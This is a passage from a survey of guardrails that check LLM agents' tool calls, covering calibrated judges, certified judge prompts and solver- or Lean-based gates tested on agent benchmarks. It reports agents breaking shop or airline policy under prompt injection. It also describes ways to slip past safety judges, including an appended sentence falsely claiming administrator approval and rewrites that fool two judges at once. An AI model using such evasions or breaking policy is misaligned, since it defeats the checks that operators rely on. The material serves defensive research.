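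Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, so each calibration set had only 17 or 18 violations. Guaranteeing that a judge misses at most 5 percent of violations requires at least 19, so every judge had to block everything. With a 10 percent limit, the open model Gemma 2 9B missed 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the users' tasks. With a 20 percent limit, it missed 14 percent, but the upper end of the error margin was 26 percent, too high to confirm that it met the limit.

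The judges' limited information explains some of this. An attacker's instruction to send a payment can look exactly like a customer's. To isolate this factor, Ray built 123 pairs in which the call and all the text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that reads only the call must score 0.5 on such pairs. When the judges also received the source, only the largest improved much. The model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier almost every time (0.967), while the one with 3 billion scored 0.561 and the one with half a billion stayed at 0.5.

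Calibration led to fewer blocked legitimate calls on a curated set of 60 actual tool calls. With a 10 percent limit, Qwen 2.5 7B blocked 3 percent of legitimate calls, the 3B version blocked 58 percent, and the 0.5B version blocked them all. The set is small, so these figures are only a rough indication that better judges can meet the same guarantee while blocking fewer legitimate calls.

### When deployment differs from calibration

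Suppose the shop calibrates its classifier on emails that contain card numbers, and the assistant later writes the email about the lady on Mill Lane. The threshold is then unreliable for the new violations, because they don't resemble the old ones. Miss rates can differ widely between datasets. In Ray's results, Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, missed 15 percent of the violations in the curated set and 46 percent of AgentDojo's attack instructions, at false-alarm rates of 9 and 10 percent respectively. A new version of the judge can also change the scores, so the shop should recalibrate after every update.

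### When an attacker rewrites the text

An attacker doesn't have to wait for the data to drift. Ray considers one who can alter what the judge reads, for instance by adding up to ρ tokens (pieces of text), while the call and its effect stay the same. The robustness margin η̄(ρ) is the largest increase in the miss probability that such an attacker can cause at any threshold. For a gate calibrated to a risk of δ over a run with H steps, the guarantee becomes:

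P(unsafe run) ≤ min{1, δ + H·η̄(ρ)}

To see how large the effect can be, Ray added the same 16-token sentence to the end of all 35 attack instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. He kept the threshold at 0.5 and tested 11 judges. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 23 to 80 percent. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer attacks with the sentence added. With a margin of 20 points, the bound reaches 100 percent within five steps.

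A second judge may not help if the same wording gets past both. Ray tried 12 rewrites on 34 attack instructions that judges had previously caught. For 41 percent of the instructions, the same rewrite pushed the scores of two large judges below the threshold.

If the shop knew the margin, it could subtract it from the target. For one decision with a 5 percent limit and a margin of 3 percentage points, it would calibrate to 2 percent, which takes 49 examples instead of 19. But testing a few rewrites gives only a lower bound on the margin, and the guarantee needs an upper bound on the effect of any rewrite within the budget. Ray lists a method for finding that upper bound as an open problem.

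### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Records of unguarded runs can't show whether a blocked assistant would give up or look for another way to send the money. Ray proves that this gap matters with two imaginary systems. In both, a run has two proposals and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Suppose the first proposal is a violation 20 percent of the time. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the second is still harmless in system A but is a violation half the time in system B.

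A gate that must never miss a harmful proposal has to block the first proposal in system A and the first two in system B. On average, it blocks 0.8 harmless proposals per run in A and 1.3 in B. The two systems produce identical unguarded records and identical scores, so no method that uses only those records and scores can predict which of the two averages will apply.

Whether the miss guarantee still holds after a block depends on what kind of violation follows. If the agent rephrases a blocked email until it looks innocent, the rephrased version is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples.

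If the developer knows how the agent reacts to being blocked, a linear program can find the best gate. In a small model by Ray, a blocked agent gets one retry, which always receives a low score. The retry is a violation 60 percent of the time if the first proposal scored high and 2 percent of the time if it scored low. To keep the risk per run at 5 percent, a gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals on average. A gate that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. The gate that stores the first score does better because it can treat the two kinds of retry differently even though their scores are the same.

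For a real agent nobody has such a model, so one has to run the agent with the gate in place. Ray did this with Qwen 2.5 7B as the agent, under prompt injection on AgentDojo, with 949 runs for each gate:

| Judge in the gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |

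The 3B gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the gate blocked 85 percent of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26 to 16 percent. The 7B gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across all tasks. Gemma 2 9B, which Ray used as the reference judge in the test on bare instructions, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds on the two sets of tasks he tried.

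Ray then reran 389 task-attack pairs with and without each gate. With the 3B gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later steps. But some of them may be chance, because the unguarded agent fell for 45 attacks in one run of these tasks and 38 in another. The agent was also small and weak, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. Even with stronger agents, developers should measure a gate on guarded runs.

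### Certifying a prompt instead of a threshold

Conformal calibration needs a score, but many hosted models return only a verdict. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) therefore certify the judge's prompt in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They look for prompts whose miss rate is provably below a limit α and choose the one that passes the most harmless texts.

Their simpler method, CPS, has a language model write 20 candidate prompts from training data. CPS then counts each prompt's misses on separate certification data and computes an upper confidence limit on its true miss rate. Testing 20 prompts gives 20 chances for a bad prompt to pass by luck, so CPS divides the permitted 10 percent chance of error among them and tests each at 0.5 percent. With 90 percent confidence, every prompt that passes has a true miss rate of at most α. This is a stronger kind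 of guarantee than Ray's average because it applies to the particular prompt that the shop installs.

It also takes more data. One test set, Deepset, has 149 attacks for certification. By this calculation, a prompt qualifies for a 10 percent certificate only if it misses at most 5 of them, or 3.4 percent. CPS found no prompt that qualified on Deepset.

The second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on their results. Normally, this search could overfit to the certification data and make the guarantee invalid, so CRISP restricts the information the search receives from that data. For each prompt, it first uses the training data to compute an upper limit on the error rate, and rejects the prompt if the limit is too high. Otherwise, it checks the limit against the certification data. If the data confirm the limit, the search receives only that confirmation. If they don't, the search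 receives a rounded error rate and uses up part of a limited budget.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection with two judges, two datasets and three limits. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in 8, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data. On BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden instructions, GPT-5.4 mini with its original prompt missed 38 percent of attacks and passed 93 percent of harmless texts. CRISP's prompts gave these results:

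| Limit on misses | Attacks missed | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

Across 50 new splits of the BIPIA data, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, all 49 prompts that CRISP certified at a 20 percent limit stayed within it, as did all 50 certified at 30 percent.

In one of their tasks, which resembles R3, the judge has to block replies that disclose private data. With the limit on missed disclosures set at 30 percent, CPS missed 15 percent and CRISP 22 percent, and both passed at least 96 percent of harmless replies. Few customers would be satisfied with a 30 percent limit.

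The certificate assumes that future texts are independent draws from the same source as the certification data, and that the judge always gives the same answer to the same text. It doesn't cover an attacker who retries with variants of a blocked text. A separate test allowed up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks and counted an attack as successful if any variant passed. Prompts from an ordinary optimiser let 80 percent of the attacks through, whereas CRISP's strictest prompt let through at most 7 percent. However, that prompt had passed only 58 percent of harmless texts in the main test, which means much of its resistance came from blocking many texts of any kind. All these tests screened texts, not tool calls.

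### Checking a text claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a text while a language model is writing it. After each claim, roughly a sentence, a guardrail model rates the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the latest claim and has the model write another. The assistant therefore doesn't have to start again, as it would if a gate blocked a finished email.

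The certificate applies to a configuration of this process, such as how strict the rating must be, and not to each claim. Kang and colleagues define the risk of a text as 1 minus the probability of "safe" that the guardrail model assigns to it. They average this risk over a calibration set and compute an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence. If the average were 5 percent over 500 texts, the limit at 90 percent confidence would be about 7 percent. Their theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of a single text, but the inequalities in the proof concern the average.

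The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the calibration requests. It also defines risk by the guardrail model's output. If that model gives the Mill Lane email a 99 percent probability of being safe, the email adds almost nothing to the certified risk, even if it is unsafe. Rewriting a text until the model classifies it as safe makes this worse, because it selects for unsafe texts that the model misclassifies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier.

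The measured risk stayed below the certified limit in tests with Llama models on two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. The method also gave lower risks than the five alternatives tested. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results. Writing ten answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds.

Kang and colleagues also claim that their basic procedure produces acceptable texts in the same relative proportions as the original model, but this is not true in general. Suppose a text begins with sentence A or sentence B, equally often, and both are acceptable. After A every continuation is acceptable, and after B only one in ten is. Among the original model's acceptable texts, 10 in 11 then begin with A. The procedure deletes only the latest claim, so half of its texts still begin with B. The risk certificate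 doesn't rely on the proportions being the same.

### Checking many rules at once

The shop has three rules, but a large organisation may have hundreds that depend on meaning. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues built a judge for this case, the VFM (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). It reads the conversation and the proposed reply or tool call once, then answers a separate yes-or-no question for each rule. The 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 rules against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds on one H100 GPU.

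The design guarantees that the verdict on one rule doesn't depend on which other rules are on the list, because the network blocks any flow of information between the questions. The shop can therefore add a rule without changing the verdicts on the existing ones. The guarantee doesn't limit errors, and a confusing text may still cause wrong verdicts on several rules at once.

Pitis and colleagues certify no error rate, but their results suggest that one would be useful. On 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models were 83 to 87 percent accurate, but they let through 19 to 26 percent of the violations, usually with high confidence. A threshold strict enough to catch such violations would probably also block many legitimate calls.

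The VFM was better at identifying which rule was violated. On DynaBench, a set of 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each, its three top-ranked rules included a violated one in every dialogue that contained a violation. When a larger model then checked only those three rules, the two models together achieved an F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, of 0.946. The VFM alone scored 0.885, and the larger model scored 0.922 when given all the rules. Pitis and colleagues recommend using the VFM to monitor agents and pass on doubtful cases, but advise against using it as the only gate.

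A gate would also need a way to handle the VFM's third verdict, "not applicable", which covers both rules that don't concern the call and rules whose outcome the text leaves unclear. The gate can ignore a rule that doesn't concern the call, but if the outcome is unclear, a conservative gate should block or escalate the call. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule applies.

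The shop could use the VFM's probabilities to calibrate a threshold for each rule. To limit missed violations to 1 percent for each of 300 rules, it would need 99 labelled violations of each rule, or nearly 30,000 in total. False alarms accumulate across rules. If 100 rules each block 1 percent of legitimate calls and their errors are independent, the gate as a whole blocks 63 percent of legitimate calls.

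## Experiments with running agents: checking each call

Most experiments that put a gate in front of each tool call use rules about structured data, such as R1 and R2, which need no judge. AgentSpec (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For R1, the trigger would be a record lookup, the predicate would be "no identity check for this customer so far", and the action would be to refuse the call. An interpreter evaluates the predicate directly, without a solver. Researchers have since used AgentSpec as a baseline for gates that do use a solver.

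### A solver in front of each call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a framework that uses the SMT solver Z3 to enforce a written policy on an agent's tool calls. With human guidance, an LLM helps translate the policy into constraints in SMT-LIB 2.0, the standard input language for SMT solvers. The constraints refer to the tool's arguments and to the state that the agent can observe. At run time, the framework intercepts each planned call, uses Z3 to check it against the constraints before it runs, and blocks it if it would violate them.

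When the agent hasn't looked up a value, a gate that relies on observable state is sound only if it checks whether the known facts allow a violation, rather than whether they allow compliance. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes a refund of 40 euros without having fetched the day's total, so `spent` is unknown. If the gate uses Z3 to look for a violation of R2, Z3 finds one with `spent = 180`, and the gate blocks the refund. But Z3 can also satisfy R2 with `spent = 0`, so a gate that treats compliance with some possible value as permission lets the refund through.

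On τ-bench, Winston and colleagues found that the solver reduced policy violations while overall task accuracy held steady. They do not claim that it eliminates violations, which can still occur if, for example, a rule is omitted in translation.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which connects the solver to the process that generates the call. Its rule language has five basic forms. Two of them require or forbid something about single calls, and the other three (Before, After and Seq) concern order. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. R1 becomes:

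∀t ( toolₜ = lookup → ∃s ( s < t ∧ toolₛ = verify ∧ customerₛ = customerₜ ∧ resultₛ = ok ) )

Here t and s are points in the trace, and ∃s means "for some s".

Rules can also refer to the tools' records through read-only functions that the developers supply. In one τ-bench task, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although the policy was in its prompt. Agent-C looks up the original payment method and rejects the call, even if the method appears nowhere in the conversation.

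With an open-weight model, one whose internals the developer can run and inspect, a call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and has the model rewrite any that fail.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need.
3. It adds the call to the trace and uses Z3 to determine whether some continuation of that trace satisfies the policy.
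4. If Z3 finds one, the call runs, and its result joins the trace. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and has the model write another call, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one.
5. If a fixed number of attempts fail, Agent-C records an error message, which the model reads before its next attempt.

Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable", so a call also fails if Z3 reaches its two-minute time limit. In the algorithm, Z3 runs only after the model has written all the arguments, although Kamath and colleagues describe the check as happening during generation. Backtracking saves Agent-C from processing the whole prompt again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities that backtracking needs, so with their models Agent-C discards the call and prompts the model again.

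Checking for a compliant continuation, as in step 3, is sound for rules about the past because the trace and the read-only functions fix all past values and leave only future ones open. Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant when a call returned by Agent-C is added, and that every run that ends normally complies with the policy. Both proofs are on paper and assume that no other process changes the tools' records in the meantime.

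The condition "ends normally" matters for a rule like "every refund is followed by a confirmation email". Agent-C allows a refund because the run can still satisfy the rule afterwards. If the assistant then stops without sending the email, Z3 finds that the finished trace breaks the rule, and Agent-C ends the run with an error status. By then the refund has already been paid, as Ray's theorem predicts for any gate whose decisions are final.

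### What Agent-C's scores measure

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They compared it with unguarded agents and, for the open-weight models, with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against the written policy. These are the retail results:

| Agent | Guard | Runs that obeyed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
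|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |

The airline results were similar for obedience, but AgentSpec and Agent-C were closer in task completion. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed 39 percent of the tasks and Agent-C completed 36 percent.

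The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that scores on retail and airline tasks combined rose from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5. These figures match the detailed results, unlike the higher ones in the earlier preprint's abstract (71.8 to 75.2 percent and 66.1 to 70.6 percent, respectively).

The last column of the table counts a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. Unguarded Qwen3-32B obeyed the policy in 38 percent of runs, so it could not have scored above 38 percent however many customers it served. Some of Agent-C's gain may therefore come from runs in which the unguarded agent did the job but skipped a required step. A shop would need a separate count to find out how many customers get what they asked for.

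One rule in the benchmark requires the customer's explicit approval before certain actions. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that records an approval in the trace and does nothing else. An agent that calls this tool without asking the customer still satisfies the formula, so the 100 percent score doesn't guarantee that customers really approved.

Agent-C also takes longer than running without a guard. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. These times cover whole tasks, so they include the solver's work and any extra steps the agent takes after a refusal.

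### A checker with its own proof

Agent-C's theorems describe an algorithm, so the code that implements it could still contain mistakes. *LEANGUARD* removes much of this risk because its rules are Lean definitions that the runtime executes directly, and Lean can also be used to prove theorems about them.

A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. For the shop, a permit would let the assistant use the refund tool, one requirement would demand an identity check, another would enforce the cap, and a forbid could rule out changes to the audit log. The decision is:

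allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a refund is allowed only if the order has not already had one, and the refund record is missing. An evaluator that treats the missing value as false would find no earlier refund and permit the call. *LEANGUARD* distinguishes a missing value from a false one and denies the call.

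A rule can require that a condition was true at the previous relevant event, was true at least once before, or has been true ever since some earlier event. Each requirement can have a time limit and can apply to a single customer, conversation or order.

When the agent proposes a refund, the host program intercepts the call and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter takes a snapshot of the database, validates the arguments and derives the facts that the rules need, so a claim on a web page that "the customer has already agreed" has no effect. If the compiled rules then allow the refund, the runtime records a reservation before the tool runs and the outcome afterwards. The reservation prevents the agent from using the same allowance twice while the payment system is still processing the first refund. If the payment system never responds, the reservation stays in place and the runtime doesn't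 retry.

A customer's approval covers one action with particular arguments, and the assistant can use it only once. If customer 17 approves a refund of 40 euros, the assistant can't use that approval for 60 euros or for a second refund of 40.

The central theorem is that the evaluator returns "true" for a history exactly when the history satisfies the rule in LeanLTL, a separate Lean library for temporal logic. Because LeanLTL's operators refer to the future and the guardrail's refer to the past, the proof lists the history with the newest event first, so that "verified at some earlier point" becomes "verified at some later position in the list". Further theorems extend this result to the complete decision, including errors. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, and checking a call requires no new proof.

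The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the Lean policy denies, provided that the adapter reports the database accurately and every consequential call passes through the runtime. The theorem assumes that the customer's recorded approval is correct. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

### Forbidden calls with and without the gate

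The main experiment used all 278 tasks in τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom domains. An LLM drafted the three policies from the benchmark's text, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. The result has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once without a gate, once with a gate that only refused, and once with a gate that also explained the refusal:

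| | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed the database | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs flagged by an LLM judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2 percent. The researchers found them by replaying the unguarded runs through the Lean rules. A replay can't determine whether the customer had approved an action, so the true number may be higher. Most other calls that broke a rule in the unguarded runs had no effect on the database. For example, 312 were malformed or addressed to a tool the agent didn't have, and none of these went through.

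The zeros follow from the design, since the gate runs only the calls that its policy admits and the replay uses the same policy to count violations. They confirm that the implementation works as intended, but they can't reveal a fault in the rules. The comparison with other guardrails also depends on the Lean rules, and a different set might rank them differently. By the Lean rules, 1.6 percent of runs with ToolSafe and 2.6 percent with Progent contained a violation that took effect, and neither rate differs significantly from the 2.0 percent without a guard.

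With feedback, the gate lowered task success by 7.9 percentage points in retail but raised it by 2.4 in airline and 2.5 in telecom. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy. One of them lets the agent modify an order only once, and it stopped 158 retail calls, which may account for some of the loss in retail.

A second experiment used DTap, a platform for attacking agents with planted or malicious instructions. The policy let agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent and that of indirect attacks from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of them require changes such as bookings or trades. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, success on them stayed at 75 percent, while the success rate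 of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. The telecom result better shows how the gate can perform when its permissions fit the job.

### Telling the agent what to do next

A gate that only blocks calls can prevent a wrong booking without helping the agent make the right one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines blocking with advice. Its example is a travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

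MENTOR writes rules about order in linear temporal logic. For a given route, the first rule is:

¬booking W distance_check

Here W means "weak until", so the agent may not make a booking until it checks the distance, and if it never checks, it may never book. The third rule restricts an argument, so MENTOR encodes it as an SMT formula in which class = business implies that the conditions for business class hold. The specification also contains duties, such as "the requested booking must eventually succeed".

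Before deployment, MENTOR turns the temporal rules into a game on a graph, where the agent chooses a tool at some positions and the environment chooses the result at others. An existing algorithm then marks the tools that are unsafe at each of the agent's positions, either because they break a rule at once or because they make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the tools that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. These markings form a strategy template, which MENTOR reuses for every task under the same manual.

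Suppose an employee asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. A language model, the labeler, converts the request into structured fields and opens a duty to book this route. The agent tries to book a train. The template marks bookings as unsafe at this point, so MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests a distance check for the route. After the agent checks the distance, the labeler labels the answer "500 km or more". The agent then tries to book a business-class flight. The template now permits a booking, but the call breaks the argument rule, so MENTOR uses Z3 to find a permitted value and suggests the same call with economy class. Once the booking succeeds, no duty is open, and the agent may finish.

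These decisions are deterministic once the labels exist, but they depend on the labels being right. Anand and colleagues also do not claim that the translated rules capture the manual correctly. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but on the main benchmark it stops doing so after 25 tool calls.

If the developer has access to the model's probabilities, MENTOR can also change them. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can only lead to unsafe tool names, and adds 0.5·b if the token leads to a suggested tool. The counter b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent passes over the suggestion. In a made-up example, the model would book a flight with probability 0.6, repeat a harmless lookup with probability 0.3 and check the distance with probability 0.1. MENTOR reduces the probability of the unsafe booking to zero and raises that of the suggested distance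 check to 0.6. After rescaling to a total of 1, the distance check has a probability of about 0.67. If the model repeats the lookup anyway, the same calculation with b = 2 gives about 0.79.

### How reliably MENTOR's agents succeed

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding measure, and a suitable one for an office that repeats the same workflow every day. The table gives the percentage of such tasks without a guard and with MENTOR's written advice in three domains:

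| Agent | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (small, open-weight) | 51 → 72 | 23 → 65 | 16 → 40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 → 77 | 49 → 63 | 21 → 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 → 72 | 58 → 72 | 23 → 26 |

Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are between 4 and 8 percentage points. Small gains, such as Haiku's in retail, may therefore be due to chance, but the larger gains are convincing. With MENTOR, Gemma 4 outperformed both unguarded commercial models in all three domains.

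Other guards helped less or made results worse. In the operations domain, Gemma 4 scored 51 percent without a guard, 62 with AgentSpec, 47 with Progent and 28 with DynaGuard.

Changing the probabilities was not consistently better than giving written advice. Gemma 4 scored 57 percent in operations with the modified probabilities and 72 percent with advice alone. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sometimes failed to act on advice, and the modified probabilities raised its scores across the main benchmark's domains from roughly 5–20 percent to roughly 30–60 percent. On a second benchmark, AgentOrca, advice worked better for the same model, which reliably completed 76 percent of the banking tasks with advice, 43 percent with modified probabilities and none without a guard.

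Anand and colleagues describe the delay from MENTOR as negligible, and their most expensive labeler cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

### What the solver, the proof and the constrained generation contribute

A solver is useful when some values are not yet fixed. Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the run can still continue without breaking the rules, and MENTOR uses it to find a tool-call argument that the rules permit. If the gate knows all the values and the rule concerns only the past, evaluating the rule directly gives the same answer as a solver. LEANGUARD evaluates its rules directly and doesn't call a solver during a run.

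A machine-checked proof guards against errors in the checker. For example, if a rule requires an identity check no more than half an hour old, a programmer might measure the half hour from the wrong event or let a check on Anna count for Ben. Testing could miss such a bug for a long time, because it changes the verdict only on unusual histories. The equivalence theorem covers all histories but, like a solver's answer, takes the rules and the facts as given.

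Constrained generation improves efficiency. Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with backtracking and with fresh prompts after each rejection. Conformance was 100 percent in both cases because the same Z3 check decided which calls could run. With backtracking, the agent completed 42 percent of retail tasks and generated 359 tokens per invocation, compared with 37 percent and 600 tokens with fresh prompts. MENTOR also checks each finished call after changing the probabilities, since arguments that are acceptable separately may still form a forbidden combination.

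All these gates decide on one call at a time, so several steps may take effect before an agent discovers that its approach cannot succeed. MENTOR's game reduces this risk by looking ahead through the rules. *Soteria* goes further and uses a program called Dafny to verify an entire plan before the agent carries it out.

### No violations does not mean no harm

On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite *LEANGUARD*. The gate admitted no calls in 158 of them and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for passport details under a pretext. In customer-service and travel attacks that DTap scores on the reply alone, *LEANGUARD* reduced the success rate only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

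The τ²-bench results also show a difference between the formal policy and the written one. Among the runs with feedback, the judge flagged 88 even though the gate had admitted every call in them. An audit found that some of these verdicts were wrong. For instance, the judge objected to 18 roaming activations that the policy allowed because the phone line was abroad. Other flagged runs involved requirements that the Lean policy omits, or approvals that the simulated confirmation screen had recorded incorrectly.

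A policy violation does not always cause harm. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. In the retail half, unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 76 percent of runs but carried out the harmful sequence of calls in only 29 percent. In the other runs that broke the policy, it may have looked up an order without authentication and then refused to change it.

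With Agent-C, the harm rate in these tasks was zero for every model, but this adds no information beyond the 100 percent conformance score. Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it both breaks the policy and achieves the attacker's goal, so a guard with no violations has a harm rate of zero by definition. A test that used a list of harmful outcomes written without reference to the policy would be more informative.

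### What happens after a refusal

When a guard only refuses a call, agents often try the same thing again. In the *LEANGUARD* experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. Anand and colleagues observed similar stalling with other guards. In one task that called for an economy booking, AgentSpec correctly blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because its judge wrongly classified them all as needing the user's confirmation.

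Feedback gives the agent the violated rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Across the five Qwen models, it reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 48 of 526 cases, compared with 34 of 620 after bare refusals. Both rates are low, partly because many refused actions had no permissible version.

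The effect of feedback on whole tasks is less certain. Bare refusals lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points from the unguarded level, a statistically significant loss. With feedback, the loss was 1.8 points and not significant. But the 2-point difference between the two kinds of refusal was not significant either. Four models did better with feedback, while the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9 percent with bare refusals to 71.2 percent with feedback. Feedback can't explain most of that fall, because the largest model solved 43 tasks with bare refusals but not with feedback, and in 35 of these the feedback run contained no refusals. With one attempt per task, ordinary variation between runs can easily produce differences of this size.

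Lean itself can also search for a repaired call. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can return the same call with 40, together with a proof that the policy permits it. The policy's author has to specify which edits preserve the user's intention, and Lean tries only those.

The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals after the experiment. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to argument values, which an edit could in principle fix. The search found a proved repair for 88 of them, taking a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70. In 64 cases the repair redirected a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it changed the payment method for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

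No agent received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with only 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs are sensible, but the agents that found the repaired call may also have been better at the rest of the task.

MENTOR comes closest to testing repairs in live runs, because its suggestions include arguments that Z3 has found to satisfy the rules. Its large gains over AgentSpec are the best evidence so far that suggesting a specific next step helps more than a refusal. But the gains may not come from the advice alone, because MENTOR also tracks open duties and reads tool outputs with a language model, whereas AgentSpec uses fixed keywords and patterns. Isolating the effect of the advice would require running MENTOR with it switched off.

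### Simulated customers and rules written for the test

Language models simulated the customers in the τ-bench and τ²-bench experiments with Agent-C and *LEANGUARD*. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, Qwen3.8-27B was the customer, the judge and one of the agents under test. It may be easier for an agent to deal with a copy of itself than with a real person, who may be impatient or misremember an order number. MENTOR was tested without simulated customers because it doesn't support conversations with people. Its retail and airline tasks are adapted from τ²-bench.

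The experiments also cover few kinds of work. All the Agent-C results come from retail and airline service, and *LEANGUARD* adds telecom and seven DTap domains. On DTap, more than 1,300 runs without the gate and more than 1,800 with it received no score, often because the conversation had become too long for the model or because the automatic judge had failed. The reported attack rates exclude these runs.

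In each experiment, the researchers prepared the rules for the same benchmark they used to test the guard. The benchmark's policy was short, complete and available in advance, and the tools returned tidy data. A company would have to start from a longer policy with unwritten exceptions. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text and got the same scores as with handwritten rules, but they tested this on only one policy with one agent.

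Comparisons between systems need similar caution. MENTOR's main benchmark, *MANTRA* (2026), comes from the same four researchers. It expresses compliance as formal checks, for example that an agent may assign a warehouse picker only after checking the inventory. Z3 searches for short traces on which these checks disagree with a separate model of the workflow. This should make the scoring more reliable, but it also means the benchmark consists of rules that a guard like MENTOR can express well. Anand and colleagues used MENTOR's own translation method to generate the AgentSpec rules for their comparison, and they left out Agent-C because they considered its code unreleased. Nobody has yet run Agent-C, *LEANGUARD* and MENTOR on the same tasks with the same agent.

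## Verifying plans and workflows before they run

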